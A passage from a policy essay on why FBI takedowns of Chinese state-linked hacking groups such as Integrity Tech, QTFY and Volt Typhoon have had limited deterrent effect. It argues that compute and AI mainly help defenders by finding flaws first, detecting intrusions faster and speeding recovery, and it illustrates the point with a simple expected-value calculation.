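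The Integrity Tech case is more discouraging. The FBI removed a botnet of more than 200,000 infected devices that investigators linked to the company, and the Treasury sanctioned the company four months later. But *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) reports that investigators found a server hosting one of the company's hacking tools in March 2026 and a working login page for another that September. The FBI seized seven domains in October. The company's customers are Chinese security agencies, so it can probably operate without access to American banks.

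QTFY was active for more than eight years before the FBI seized its main platforms. According to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, the FBI had been investigating the group since at least 2019. On one day in 2024, QTFY's scanner processed more than two million scanning and attack tasks, and that September the group broke into three national laboratories. The seizure cut off access to the scanner, but the group's programmers are still in China and presumably still have their code.

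These operations force hackers to rebuild and give defenders technical details that help them find intruders. They may also have prevented some attacks. But they have not made China's government stop targeting infrastructure or spying. In April 2026, CISA and its foreign partners still described networks of hijacked devices as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way for hackers to operate, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

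### What compute still contributes

Libicki's doubts about retaliation don't apply to denial. According to RAND's study, "there is, in the end, no forced entry in cyberspace", because an intruder can only use an opening that the system provides. Defenders with enough compute can look for those openings first. Silent Train's operators used at least four previously unknown flaws in network-management software. Each was in a product with many customers, so finding it early could have protected all those customers.

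Compute can also speed up detection. Volt Typhoon can rebuild a chain of relays in less than two minutes. If a defender takes an hour to find and block each new chain, the group loses at most two minutes in every 62, or about 3% of its time. To keep the group offline half the time, the defender would have to find and block each chain within two minutes, which only an automated system could do. More chips won't help if the intruder has erased the logs, so organisations also need to keep copies out of an intruder's reach.

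The harm from a cyber attack depends largely on how long the victim takes to recover. Libicki treats the two as roughly proportional. AI can help engineers find altered software and rebuild damaged systems, but a power company may also need spare transformers and staff who can run the grid by hand.

In the example with cheap AI attacks, the attacker expected to gain 50 at a cost of 11. If faster recovery halves the value of a successful attack from 100 to 50, the expected gain falls to 25, and the attack is still worthwhile. If better security also reduces the chance of success from 50% to 20%, the expected gain falls to 10, which is less than the attack costs. The defender can do both without identifying the attacker or threatening anyone.
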